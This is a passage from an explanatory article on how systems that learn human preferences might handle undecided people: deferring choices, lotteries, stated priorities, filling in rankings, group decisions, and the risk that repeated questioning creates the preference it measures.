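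Returning the final choice to the person avoids imposing a ranking they don't have, but it takes their time, and they may be no better able to choose than the system is. It also works better when there is a status quo to keep. An investor who cannot rank two portfolios can keep the one they have, but a hospital with one kidney and two patients has no such default. In that case people might prefer the system to draw lots, as many participants in the kidney studies did. A system that uses lotteries repeatedly should also keep track of what a person has already given up, to avoid the losing swaps from A+ to B to A.

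Asking for reasons can help when the comparison leaves out something important. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to state their priorities first, in text or through structured questions, and then using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. The person in the two-kidney example could say that each patient should get one. But turning such statements into mathematics introduces new choices. "Save as many people as possible" could mean saving the larger group in most cases or in every case, and the person may not know which they meant. People may also make up their reasons after the fact.

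The system can also complete the ranking itself, for example by setting the weight on work at 0.5. This makes its decisions quick and consistent, and protects the person from swaps that leave them worse off. But the system has then chosen the weight rather than learned it. Flanigan and Si use a weighted sum of priorities to measure losses in their simulations, but explicitly do not claim that the person prefers the option with the highest sum. A system that completes a ranking should therefore record which comparisons came from the person and which it filled in. It could then reconsider the filled-in ones if the person objected or the stakes rose. Completing the ranking makes most sense for frequent, minor choices that are easy to reverse, where asking every time would be worse than making a poor choice.

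Why a person is undecided also matters when a system makes decisions for a group. If one member does not care which option the group takes, the others can decide without imposing anything on that member. If the member is torn between two serious considerations, going with the others may still be reasonable, but it settles a conflict the member had left open. Flanigan and Si suggest using reports of indifference to find room for agreement and reports of conflict to identify difficult trade-offs.

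Any system that keeps asking questions may create the preference it records. If the system first asks about the work in each job, a person with no settled weight might start with 0.6, which makes A better by 0.4 points. If it first asks about friends, they might start with 0.4, which makes B better by 1.4. People who notice that a question has come up before often try to repeat their answer, so after a few rounds the person's choices would fit a single weight, and the learner would appear to have discovered a weight that was already there. An active learner that keeps returning to the most uncertain pair would press the person hardest on the comparisons where they had no view.

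A developer could check for this by randomizing the order of the early questions, as in the experiment proposed earlier to test whether people discover a ranking or form one. If users who started with different questions end up with different estimated weights, at least part of what the system learned came from its own questions. The test works only for groups of users, because each person goes through the questions in just one order. For an individual, the system can keep the earliest answers, including any "undecided", and show the person what has changed before it acts on later answers.
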